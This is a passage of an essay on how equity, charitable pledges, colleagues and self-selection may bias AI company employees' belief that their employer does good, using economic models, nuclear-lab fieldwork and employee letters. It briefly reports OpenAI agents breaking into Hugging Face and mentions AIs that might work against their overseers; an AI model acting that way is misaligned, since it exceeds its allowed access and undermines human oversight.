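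He weighed this against what the money could do. He could donate some of it, and he acknowledged that he also wanted security, the freedom to fund his own projects, and the means to help his family. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its stock lose value. He also said he would keep reconsidering and might give up the equity if his role or the situation changed.

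Carlsmith's plan to live within his means is the most useful part of the arrangement, because it lowers the financial cost of leaving before he has any reason to leave. His promise to reconsider whether to keep his equity is less reassuring. If the equity biases him, it could also bias that decision, and by then the shares may be worth much more. This objection to the arrangement is not evidence of what Carlsmith believes or why.

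Another Anthropic employee defended keeping his equity. He said he had never noticed it affecting him when he argued internally for commercially costly measures, and he thought his colleagues and his secure, prestigious job biased him much more. A critic replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to believe him. His record of arguing for costly measures would be better evidence than his introspection, if outsiders could see it.

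TurnTrout planned to work on safety at DeepMind and did not want to make decisions about releasing models while thinking that he might get richer from what he called "societally risky plays". He still wanted to keep his pay, and declining the stock would have meant giving up more of it than he had realized. He and habryka considered whether he could sell his future shares in advance, bet against Google's stock, or use options to lock in roughly the current price. Each plan was awkward because he didn't know how long he would stay or how many more shares he might receive. Then his contract arrived, and it referred to a ban on employees hedging Google stock, which he thought would probably rule out most of these plans.

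Several commenters recommended selling the shares as soon as they vest. This is easy, and a financial adviser would probably suggest it anyway to avoid having so much wealth in one company, but the employee still has a financial stake in the unvested shares. Habryka thought it important to prepare for the chance that a safety researcher could one day be among the people able to halt Google's AI work, which would have a large effect on the stock. TurnTrout replied that if he ever became that important, he could adopt a more expensive plan then.

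### Money that goes to a spouse or a charity

A person's financial stake in an AI company may include a spouse's equity as well as her own pay. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, owns about 240 million shares, and according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, her disclosed holding includes options and stock units belonging to her husband, Holden Karnofsky. Before he worked at Anthropic, Karnofsky wrote about AI risk while married to its president. He acknowledged a significant conflict of interest, and said that it would remain even if she gave up all her equity, because nobody married to a company's president could claim to be impartial about it. He also said that nearly all the policies he advocated would lower the value of that equity, if they affected it at all.

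Donating shares removes some of the personal motive. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, each founder's stake was worth about $19.9 billion at the listing price, so each would keep about $4 billion. After the donation, a fall in the share price would cost a founder a fifth as much as it would have otherwise, but each would still have a lot of money at stake.

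Other employees can also pledge shares, and Anthropic matches their gifts. Those hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company donates three shares for each one. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, and the company matches them one for one. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's matching gifts could total about $53 billion.

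Habryka suggested that TurnTrout could promise to donate any gains on his Google stock. TurnTrout pointed out that he would still have a conflict, "albeit a smaller one", if he wanted the charity to have the money. A generous donation match can make the conflict larger instead.

Suppose an employee hired before May 2024 has $10 million in vested shares and pledges half. She keeps $5 million, and once the company adds its $15 million, her chosen charity is due to receive $20 million. If the share price then falls by 10 percent, she loses $500,000 and the charity loses $2 million. Let w be how much she values a dollar for the charity compared with a dollar of her own. In terms of her own money, her stake in the share price was $10 million before the pledge, and afterwards it is

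5 + 20w million dollars

This is more than $10 million if w is greater than 1/4. So if she cares about the charity's money a third as much as her own, the pledge gives her more reason to want the share price to rise. For a later hire who pledges a quarter of the same holding, the stake is 7.5 + 5w million dollars, which is more than $10 million only if w is greater than 1/2. Without a match, a pledge increases her stake only if she values the charity's money more than her own.

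The charitable motive lasts only until the charity sells the donated shares, because a later fall in the price doesn't reduce what it received. An employee who wants to protect her judgment therefore has reason to give early to a charity that sells immediately, although her gift might raise less money if the price keeps rising. She may find a charitable motive harder to guard against than a selfish one. Most people know to be suspicious when a conclusion would make them rich, but wanting more money for malaria nets or AI safety research feels like a good reason to hope the company succeeds.

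According to thezvi, Anthropic is giving its employees special shares that carry votes on certain matters, allocated almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged most of her wealth may therefore have more say in the company.

The donations also bear on whether the company is net positive, so the engineer may fairly count the billions of dollars that would go to effective charities. She would have to subtract what the same money would have done if investors and customers had spent it elsewhere, then compare the remainder with any harm the company's technology causes.

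## Colleagues, status and identity as stakes

The Anthropic employee who defended keeping his equity, in the discussion of Joe Carlsmith's decision, thought that his colleagues and his job biased him much more than the equity did. He also listed other pressures, including a fear of saying something wrong or hurting people's feelings, and the appeal of being in the know. He said that even choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily has ten times as much effect as equity on how a person approaches these questions.

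He also had an argument for this. His colleagues have promised large sums to the kinds of causes he supports, so he would want the company to succeed even if he owned no shares. He estimated that giving up his own shares would leave 99 percent of that charitable motive in place. This is a fair point about the charitable money, but it doesn't cover any money he might keep for himself.

Another participant in the discussion agreed that friends and colleagues probably bias people more than equity does, but concluded that employees should both refuse the equity and make an explicit plan for the social bias. That seems the better conclusion, because a small bias can be much easier to remove than a large one. Suppose an engineer's surroundings add ten percentage points to her confidence in her company and her shares add one. Changing her contract to pay her in cash instead of shares would remove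 the one point, but no change to her contract could stop her friends from influencing her.

### Rewards that don't come from the payroll

Suppose the engineer owns no shares and could earn the same salary elsewhere. She would still have a lot to lose by turning against her company. Her teammates are her closest friends, she sees results months before the public does, and strangers are impressed when she says where she works. She would also like to think she has spent her thirties on something good.

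She could keep most of this by pretending. If she decided that the company was harmful and told nobody, her friends would still invite her to dinner and her manager would still show her the new results. But she can keep a clear conscience only if she believes that her work does good. Pretending to close friends every day is also tiring and risky, so it may be easier to keep their approval by sincerely agreeing with them.

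The philosopher Daniel Williams defends a general version of this idea in *Socially adaptive belief*. He argues that people sometimes form beliefs because they unconsciously expect others to reward them for it. Others often reward beliefs that have little evidence behind them and punish reasonable ones, so beliefs formed this way can drift from the evidence. Williams uses this to explain several things that psychologists usually treat separately, including identity-protective cognition, in which people judge evidence in ways that protect their place in a group.

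However, people need reasons they find convincing before they can believe what would please their friends. In *The Marketplace of Rationalizations* (2022), Williams argues that when many people want to believe similar things, others compete to supply the reasons in exchange for money or social rewards. His main example is political media. An AI company could work the same way on a small scale. If thousands of clever people would like to think their work does good, whoever finds a new argument that it does will earn their gratitude, and the engineer won't need to invent one herself. The argument may still be sound, but her colleagues have probably looked less hard for its flaws than they would have for flaws in an argument against the company.

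### Believing that a dangerous job is safe

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens described in 1982 how someone could come to hold a comfortable belief without any encouragement from colleagues. In their model, as summarized by FEE, an American free-market organisation, workers first accept a dangerous job because it pays well. To reduce the cognitive dissonance of having chosen danger, they come to believe the job is safe. When safety equipment becomes available, they don't buy it, since they no longer think they need it. Yang (2025) describes the change as gradual, with people getting used to the danger and caring less about safety rules.

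The evidence from dangerous industries doesn't fit this very well, because it suggests that people don't simply believe whatever would make them comfortable. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cite an earlier finding by Viscusi that workers in riskier industries saw their jobs as riskier. A Cato Institute article adds that workers learn about hazards on the job and can quit if they don't like what they find, and it points to high turnover in risky work. Neither finding rules out self-deception, since a miner can know that his job is more dangerous than a clerk's and still underestimate how dangerous it is.

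An engineer at an AI company has less to correct her beliefs about her work than a miner does. The miner sees colleagues get hurt, and if he underestimates the danger he may get hurt himself. If the engineer is wrong that her company does more good than harm, most of the harm falls on other people, so she has less to lose from a comfortable mistake than he does, at least if she thinks only of herself.

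### When denial spreads and when it limits itself

Akerlof and Dickens's worker deceives himself on his own. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asks what happens when people who depend on one another can all deceive themselves. In his model, everyone in a group receives the same news about a joint project. If the news is bad, each person can accept it and stop working, or put it out of mind and carry on. Those who deny the news can look forward to success for a while, but they waste their effort and may do damage.

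What a person has to face if she accepts the bad news depends on what her colleagues do. She expects their work to bring her

d × p × L

where d is how far her future depends on her colleagues, p is the proportion of them in denial, and L is what the project is worth when the news is bad. Suppose d is 0.8 and L is −10, so that carrying on does harm. If one colleague in ten is in denial, she faces a loss of 0.8. If nine in ten are, she faces a loss of 7.2. The truth has become nine times as painful, so she has more reason to look away too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

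The effect reverses when carrying on would still do some good. If L is 5, she gains 0.4 from her colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm when one in ten is in denial and 3.6 when nine in ten are. Their denial makes the bad news easier for her to accept, which limits how far denial spreads. Bénabou's example is a bank that makes ordinary mortgages, which stay profitable in a mild recession. He contrasts it with firms like Enron and Lehman Brothers, whose strategies could be either very profitable or disastrous.

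When people depend on one another enough, two companies could have the same facts and the same kind of staff, yet one could settle into realism and the other into denial. Let H be what the project is worth when the news is good, and q the chance of good news. Both outcomes are possible, for some range of how much people enjoy being hopeful, if

(1 − q)(H − L) < d × (−L)

If H is 10, L is −10 and q is 0.8, the left side is 4 and the right side is 10d, so d must be greater than 0.4. Bénabou also shows that someone who would always face the facts when working alone can always deny them in a group.

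In this model, nobody punishes dissent or copies anyone else, so ten employees could agree without any pressure to conform, and their agreement could still be weak evidence. Staff also tend to follow their leaders into realism or denial, because a manager's mistakes affect them more than theirs affect her.

Bénabou thinks groups are most at risk when they work on new and complex technology that will probably pay off but has a small chance of disaster, and when members can't easily leave. Frontier AI is that kind of technology. Many researchers can move to a rival, but that wouldn't protect them from a worldwide catastrophe, and Bénabou makes the same point about global warming. People outside the companies couldn't escape one either, so they also have a motive to deny the danger. Some employees don't deny it. Carlsmith said publicly, as he left for Anthropic, that the technology such companies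 are building has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, so any convenient belief he has must be something other than that the work is safe.

### Evidence about self-image and insiders

Bénabou describes two sets of experiments in which the main stake was how people saw themselves. Eil and Rao, and separately Möbius and colleagues, repeatedly gave people accurate information about their rank on an intelligence test, and Eil and Rao did the same for physical attractiveness. Both teams paid participants to state honestly where they thought they ranked. In both studies, people adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and came closer to the correct adjustment after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact rank. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, which suggests that people were protecting their self-image, not just making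 statistical errors.

An engineer who learns that her company has done harm also receives bad news about herself, so she might respond the same way. But her intelligence is more personal than her employer's effect on the world, and she may not identify with the company at all.

Bénabou cites Cheng and colleagues, who studied what managers in the mortgage securitization business did with their own money. These managers were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. That is good evidence that they believed what people in their industry were saying about house prices, but it doesn't show why, since their pay, their colleagues and years of watching prices rise could each have led them to believe it.

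Levy (2022) argues in *Bad Beliefs* that people usually come to hold bad beliefs by responding rationally to evidence, rather than through bias. Much of that evidence concerns what other people think, and everyone has to rely on it. On this view, a new employee who finds that her well-informed colleagues think the company does good has a reason to agree with them, and agreeing would be rational even if they were wrong.

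Levy's main examples are beliefs that conflict with an expert consensus, such as climate change denial, and no such consensus exists on whether an AI company is net positive. Still, his account and Williams's lead to different predictions about the engineer. If she defers to people she thinks are well informed, she should pick up their unwelcome opinions as readily as their welcome ones. If she wants their approval or a clear conscience, she should be quicker to accept that the company does good than to accept, say, that its security is poor.

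### Among the weapons scientists at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied a workplace where the moral question was at least as serious. He had campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons before moving in 1987 to Livermore, California, home to one of the two American laboratories that design them. Gusterson explains in *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?* that the cafeteria was the only part of the laboratory he was allowed to enter. So he shared three homes with people who worked at the laboratory, went to church with them, played in their sports league and recorded their life histories. He started with one scientist, who gave him the names of five colleagues, and they introduced him to others.

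He had expected conservatives but found more liberals, some of whom had protested against the Vietnam War. When he asked why they had joined, they talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the equipment. They believed that nuclear weapons prevented wars and that nobody would ever use the ones they designed. Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, reports his account of a former war protester who left graduate school when there were few jobs for physicists. The man decided that designing conventional weapons would mean killing people, but that designing nuclear ones would save lives through deterrence. That conclusion was convenient for someone who needed the work, although many people with no job at stake also believed in deterrence.

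Scientists repeatedly told Gusterson that he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about the ethics of their work and their colleagues didn't. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, said that most employees took the job because they needed work and the pay was good, and had never thought much about its morality (quoted from Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites* by the Los Alamos Study Group). Gusterson concluded that people did think about the ethics of their work, but that the laboratory gave them nowhere to discuss it together. If so, colleagues' approval can't have worked mainly through arguments about ethics. People may have learned what to think from the daily work instead.

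Nuclear tests were a large part of that work. According to *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), MIT Technology Review's review of the book, Gusterson thought that carrying out difficult tests together strengthened the scientists' ties to one another and their shared assumption that competent people could control the weapons. They then extended this confidence to the whole system of deterrence, though a successful test doesn't show that deterrence is safe. The security checks required for access to secrets made them proud to belong to a select group. The checks also made them wary of doing anything that might look suspicious, such as attending a meeting of peace activists, and so could cut them off from criticism.

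Gusterson also found that most people at the laboratories had never heard of Article 6 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promised to negotiate an end to the arms race. In an interview with Caldicott, he recalls a warhead designer who denied that the promise existed until Gusterson posted him a copy. This looks like a failure to examine an awkward question, though the designer may have known no less than other Americans, since Gusterson says that American newspapers reported the commitment much better in later years.

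The clearest case of belief following interest is Livermore's position on whether nuclear weapons need testing. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Gusterson recalls that in the late 1980s Livermore insisted that ageing weapons couldn't be trusted without tests. One designer, Ray Kidder, disagreed in public. In 1993 the directors of the weapons laboratories lost the argument in Washington, and one of them offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories kept the same resources. The government agreed to a programme that initially cost $4.5 billion a year. Within a decade Livermore had reversed its position and built a consensus among its staff around the new one.

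The staff may have had good reasons to change their minds, since the money bought lasers and supercomputers that let them study the weapons in new ways. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reported in 1996 that the laboratory was divided by age, with older scientists still convinced that they needed to explode bombs to test them. The older scientists had built their skills and standing on those explosions, while younger colleagues could build theirs on simulations. Each generation's opinion suited its own expertise, perhaps because it knew those methods best or because its standing depended on them.

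Gusterson's own case shows that someone can be affected without being on the payroll. He told Dreifus that he had absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb and no longer had nightmares about nuclear war, though the end of the Cold War would also have eased his fears. His opinions seem to have changed less than his feelings. MIT News wrote that he had come to see weapons work as "important and honorable", but in the passage it quotes from his book, that is the view of a designer he once debated. In later talks he was still questioning the scientists' faith that the missiles would stay in their silos.

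We can't tell from this whether the designers were right about deterrence. The reviewer in MIT Technology Review thought they were wrong and blinded by their investment in the work, but acknowledged that they might be right. The reviewer also criticized Gusterson for leaving the question aside. Nor can we tell from the fieldwork how much the laboratory changed people, because Gusterson had no record of what they believed before they joined.

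### Whether colleagues matter more than money

Stakes other than money can bias people. The tournament debaters leaned towards sides they had drawn by lot, and the people in the intelligence experiments stood to earn more by accepting bad news. But these participants didn't also own shares worth millions, so the studies can't show which kind of stake biases people more.

The ranking may also mean less than it appears to, because an employee's colleagues own shares too. Suppose equity directly adds one percentage point to each employee's confidence in the company, and each employee also picks up nine-tenths of the average bias among their colleagues. The average bias x then satisfies x = 1 + 0.9x, so x is 10 points. If one engineer refuses her equity, her bias falls only to 9 points, so she could truthfully say her colleagues affect her far more than her shares would. Yet if nobody at the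 company had equity, nobody in this example would be biased. The numbers are invented, but they show how the Anthropic employee could be right about his own shares while his critics are right about equity in general.

Surveys could help to separate the two influences by comparing people who have only one of them.

| | Owns shares in the company | Owns no shares |
|---|---|---|
| Works there | Money and colleagues | Colleagues only |
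| Has left | Mainly money | Neither, or much less of both |

If current employees thought equally well of the company whether or not they held shares, and former employees with shares thought much worse of it, colleagues would seem to influence opinions more than shares do. But people often leave because they have doubts, so researchers would need to ask the same people before and after they left. They would also need to promise anonymity and say what alternative they were comparing the company with when they asked whether it was "net positive".

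Anthropic's donation-matching rules offer a neater comparison. Staff hired just before 17 May 2024 can get a much more generous match than those hired just after, but both groups work in the same offices with the same colleagues. If those with the better match thought more highly of the company, the money promised to charity would be a likely reason. To study colleagues' influence, a company could check whether staff transferred between teams for unrelated reasons shifted towards their new teammates' opinions. Some of this shift would be ordinary learning, so it would help to ask about unwelcome opinions as well as flattering ones.

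### After the shares and after the job

An employee who sells all her shares keeps her friends, her position and her wish to think well of her work. If she resigns, she loses some of these, but perhaps not the most important. Her closest friends may still work at the company, and she still has a reason to believe the years she spent there were worthwhile. If a new employer hired her because of where she used to work, her standing also depends partly on the company's reputation.

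Leaving a job can be harder when the work is secret. Livermore's scientists couldn't always show other employers what they had done, and Gusterson told MIT News that they had "mortgaged their careers" to national defence. AI researchers can leave more easily because rival companies compete to hire them.

Resigning can also give someone a stake on the other side. A person who gave up a good job on principle has a motive to believe that the company deserved it, and any friends she makes among its critics may like her better for saying so. Her opinion deserves attention because she knows the company, but leaving it doesn't make her neutral.

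If the engineer stays, she can weaken the social stake by keeping some close friends who would think no less of her whichever way she changed her mind. The company can also help by protecting dissenters before any bad news arrives, because in Bénabou's model everyone may prefer not to hear the news once it comes.

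## What AI company employees say about their employers

More than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a public letter about the technology they build, and a few have explained at length why they work on it. People don't always say publicly what they think, and we can't tell from their pay whether they have. But their statements show which beliefs they will defend in public, and some of these statements cost the speaker money.

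### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, points out that the employees wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and did not call for one now.

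akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. Nobody on the first day's list gave xAI as an employer, though Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* includes xAI among the signers' employers.

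Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, estimated on the first evening what share of each company had signed.

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff, from LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These figures are rough. Trask counted signers by searching the page for each company's name, so he may have counted some people twice. The last row probably overstates the share at Google DeepMind, because some of the 199 work in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business.

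Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, disliked petitions or never seen it. The letter may have circulated more widely at Anthropic than at the other companies, so the gap between them doesn't show that Anthropic's staff worry more.

For most signers, the letter was hardly a statement against their own interest. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among those who signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So an OpenAI engineer who signed was agreeing with her bosses. But 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, so some may have expected trouble.

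Company leaders had already acknowledged the danger in 2023, when Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The signers disagreed about how urgent the danger was. Seventy of them added comments. David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a careless attempt to slow AI down could do more harm than good, and he signed because he wanted any attempt to be planned in advance.

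People could sign the letter whether they thought their own company was the world's best hope or part of the problem. Of the 70 commenters, only Swante Scholz of Google singled out his own employer for making the danger worse. He worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe much more likely.

### Far fewer signatures for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a stronger demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists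 six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind among the signers, but none of Meta or xAI, and no leader of any of the five companies.

Fifteen people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2025 statement, while 1,054 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the 2026 letter on its first day. The statement's ban would have stopped the companies from building what they are working towards, whereas the letter's tools for pacing could leave them in business. We would expect this difference if employees avoid demands that threaten their jobs. But they also had other reasons to prefer the letter. Two of their employers endorsed it, and it came out soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

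A missing signature can also be weak evidence of disagreement. When asked why he hadn't signed the 2025 statement, Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, said he supported the right kind of global ban but had hesitated over the condition about public support and wanted to think it through.

Employees have also opposed particular deals. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter that urged limits on military AI while both companies were reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The signers were asking their employers to turn down business, so their letter is better evidence of independence than one their employers endorsed. But an employee can object to one contract and still think the company does good overall.

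A survey could count the employees who disagree as well as those who agree, but only if enough of them answered. Suppose 30 percent of a company's staff respond, and 80 percent of those say the company is net positive. The true share of staff who think so could be anywhere from 24 to 94 percent, depending on the views of those who didn't respond. Researchers would also have to ask employees about their own company and report their answers separately from those of academics. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for how AI developers could halt work together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That figure combines all the experts' answers and concerns what companies ought to do, so we can't infer from it whether employees think their companies do more good than harm.

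### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation where he had studied AI risk for years, to join Anthropic, and he explained the move in a long and unusually detailed public post. He estimates at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and he writes in the post that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it. He adds that everyone who works there should face this.

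He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find. It rests on the hope that controlling such systems won't require a major scientific advance or, if it does, that less capable AIs can make that advance quickly. People will struggle to check the AIs' work, and some of the AIs might be working against them. He concludes that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build it is that somebody else may build it anyway.

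His case for Anthropic starts from the claim that frontier companies are unusually well placed to study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models and publish the results, set an example of good safety practice, and support regulation with the authority of an industry leader. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that the benefits outweigh whatever it adds to the race and to risky development. When he pictures the AI industry with and without Anthropic, he feels worse about the industry without it.

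He has several reservations about this argument. Imagining a world without Anthropic also means imagining what its staff would be doing instead, and he thinks the company may already employ too many of the people who care most about safety. He distrusts any argument that depends on Anthropic making large commercial sacrifices. He calls the company net positive "in expectation", meaning on average across possible outcomes, but is less sure of this than he would like.

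The argument depends most on the claim that the good outweighs the harm, and Carlsmith offers no estimate of either. Readers can check whether Anthropic publishes safety research, but not how much faster its rivals move because Anthropic exists. For that they have only his judgment, which he admits is uncertain.

He also says his decision does not depend on the company being net positive. He knows people who work on safety at institutions he thinks are much more likely to do net harm, and he believes they are right to work there. His own job was to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He acknowledges the objection that the greatest danger may come from AIs that ignore such documents. But he thinks an AI could also cause a catastrophe by obeying bad instructions, and that many cases lie between obeying and disobeying. He also thinks the document's contents could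 affect whether people misuse AI to seize power.

If Carlsmith can justify his job even at a harmful company, he has less need to believe that Anthropic is net positive, but more need to believe that his own work helps. This doesn't show that either belief is false.

Carlsmith has continued to argue publicly for restraint since joining Anthropic. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* examined in March 2026 how people might hold AI development back, and in July he signed the letter. Before he took the job, he and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval to write about his work there but could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. Carlsmith thinks that a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence yet. He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should now shut down on its own, since some competitors say they will go ahead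 regardless. He adds that there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

### What staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta have said

People at other companies have been as blunt about the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that nobody is willing to leave unilaterally. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Michael Tontchev of Meta compared controlling a rogue superintelligence to playing chess against it and said "you will just lose."

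These comments explain why the signers want governments to help the companies slow down together. No commenter argues, as Carlsmith does, that their own employer does more good than harm. The comments about the race support at most the weaker claim that one company would achieve little by stopping alone. If true, this suggests that the company makes little difference to the race either way. To show that the company does more good than harm, an employee would also have to argue that it does something useful that its competitors would not.

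Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in posts reported in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks. He said people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. This is one man's account of other people's thinking, and he gave it while criticizing both companies.

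### Danger and the company's effect on it

All this suggests that being paid by an AI company has not stopped many employees from saying that AI is dangerous. The belief that would suit them may instead be that their company improves the outcome by taking part in AI development.

Suppose an employee puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks her company makes the world safer if she believes the chance would have been 22 percent without it, and more dangerous if she believes it would have been 18 percent. Her wish to keep her job with a clear conscience could move her estimate for a world without the company from 18 to 22 percent, without changing the 20 percent she gives in public. That shift of only four points is about as large as the average shift in the debaters' factual beliefs, though the debaters were judging very different questions.

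Believing that AI is dangerous may make an AI company employee's job easier to justify, if she also believes that other companies would build it anyway and that hers is more careful. On that view, her work could save lives, so she might be quite comfortable with a high estimate of the danger. Her frankness about the danger doesn't show that she is equally impartial about her employer.

### Statements that cost money

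Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have restricted his criticism, although he expected to lose his vested equity as a result. OpenAI later said that it would not take the equity back. His refusal is still good evidence that he cared more about being free to criticize the company than about the money, but it doesn't show that his criticisms were correct.

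That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking the companies not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns. The New York Post (2024) reported that 11 of the 13 had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and quoted the company as saying it was proud of its safety record. The Hill reported that six signers withheld their names. Two of the named signers, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, share their names with Anthropic employees on the 2026 list. If they are the same people, they publicly criticized AI companies without concluding that nobody should work for one.

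Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before the first of his equity there would have vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". She doesn't say what the shares would have been worth. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he was also criticizing, and the slowdown he wanted could reduce the value of that equity. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry.

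His resignation is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but he did not accuse Anthropic of hiding any misconduct. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he predicted that companies under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also denied that warnings of extinction were a marketing stunt. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he said that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press and express their fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate how worried they are.

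The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Saying this probably hurt him less than it would have at a company that denied the danger, since Anthropic's own chief executive had been warning of extinction for years.

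Coxon and Hubinger agree that the technology could kill everyone and that Anthropic doesn't yet know how to prevent it, but one resigned and the other stayed. Coxon argues that people should join the race only if they are extraordinarily confident that there is no better way forward, and he is optimistic that the companies could agree to slow down. He told Mills that paranoia about OpenAI and China, which he sometimes felt was excessive, helped to justify pressing ahead. Carlsmith also wants the companies to slow down together, but he thinks safety researchers can do good inside them in the meantime. Senior people at four competing companies signed the July letter, which gives Coxon's optimism some support, but they asked only for the means to slow down and did not promise to use them.

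## Whether companies change minds or hire people who already agree

Coxon thinks AI companies should stop racing and left Anthropic, while Hubinger shares much of his fear and stayed. When people who object to a company's work leave or never apply, those who remain will mostly approve of the work, even if nobody there has ever changed their mind. Widespread agreement among staff can therefore come from who joins, stays and leaves, or from people changing their minds after they acquire a stake.

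### How 40 percent becomes 87 percent

Suppose an AI company could recruit from 1,000 qualified people, and 400 of them think the company is net positive compared with a world where it never existed. Half of those 400 join. Only 5 percent of the other 600 join, perhaps because they like the work or hope to improve the company from inside. The company then has 230 employees, and 200 of them, or 87 percent, think it is net positive, even though nobody has changed their mind.

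The result depends on how much more readily believers join than doubters. Here believers are ten times as likely to join, so they make up 40 percent of candidates but 87 percent of staff. If they were only twice as likely to join, they would make up 57 percent of staff.

If a third of the 30 doubters come to think well of the company over the next few years, the number of believers rises to 210, or 91 percent of staff. If a fifth of the believers and three-fifths of the remaining doubters then leave, 168 believers and 8 doubters remain, so 95 percent of staff agree. Assuming the converts leave at the same rate as other believers, only 8 of the 168 changed their minds.

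A second company recruits 230 people from the same pool, but opinions make no difference to who joins. It starts with 92 believers and 138 doubters. If 108 of the doubters later change their minds, it will also have 200 believers. A poll would then show 87 percent agreement, the same as at the first company before anyone there converted or left, but more than half of the second company's believers would have formed their opinion after joining.

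### What the order means for one employee

If the engineer thought well of her company before she had any prospect of working there, critics are wrong to attribute that opinion to her salary and shares. She might still have held it for a bad reason, such as picking it up from friends, but that is a different criticism.

Her stake could also explain why she has kept the opinion. Suppose she had good reasons for it when she joined, but a damaging report two years later would have changed her mind if she had worked elsewhere. Her belief would be older than her job, but she would now hold it partly because of the job. The fact that she held the opinion before she joined is a better reason to trust her original judgment than to trust how she has weighed the evidence since.

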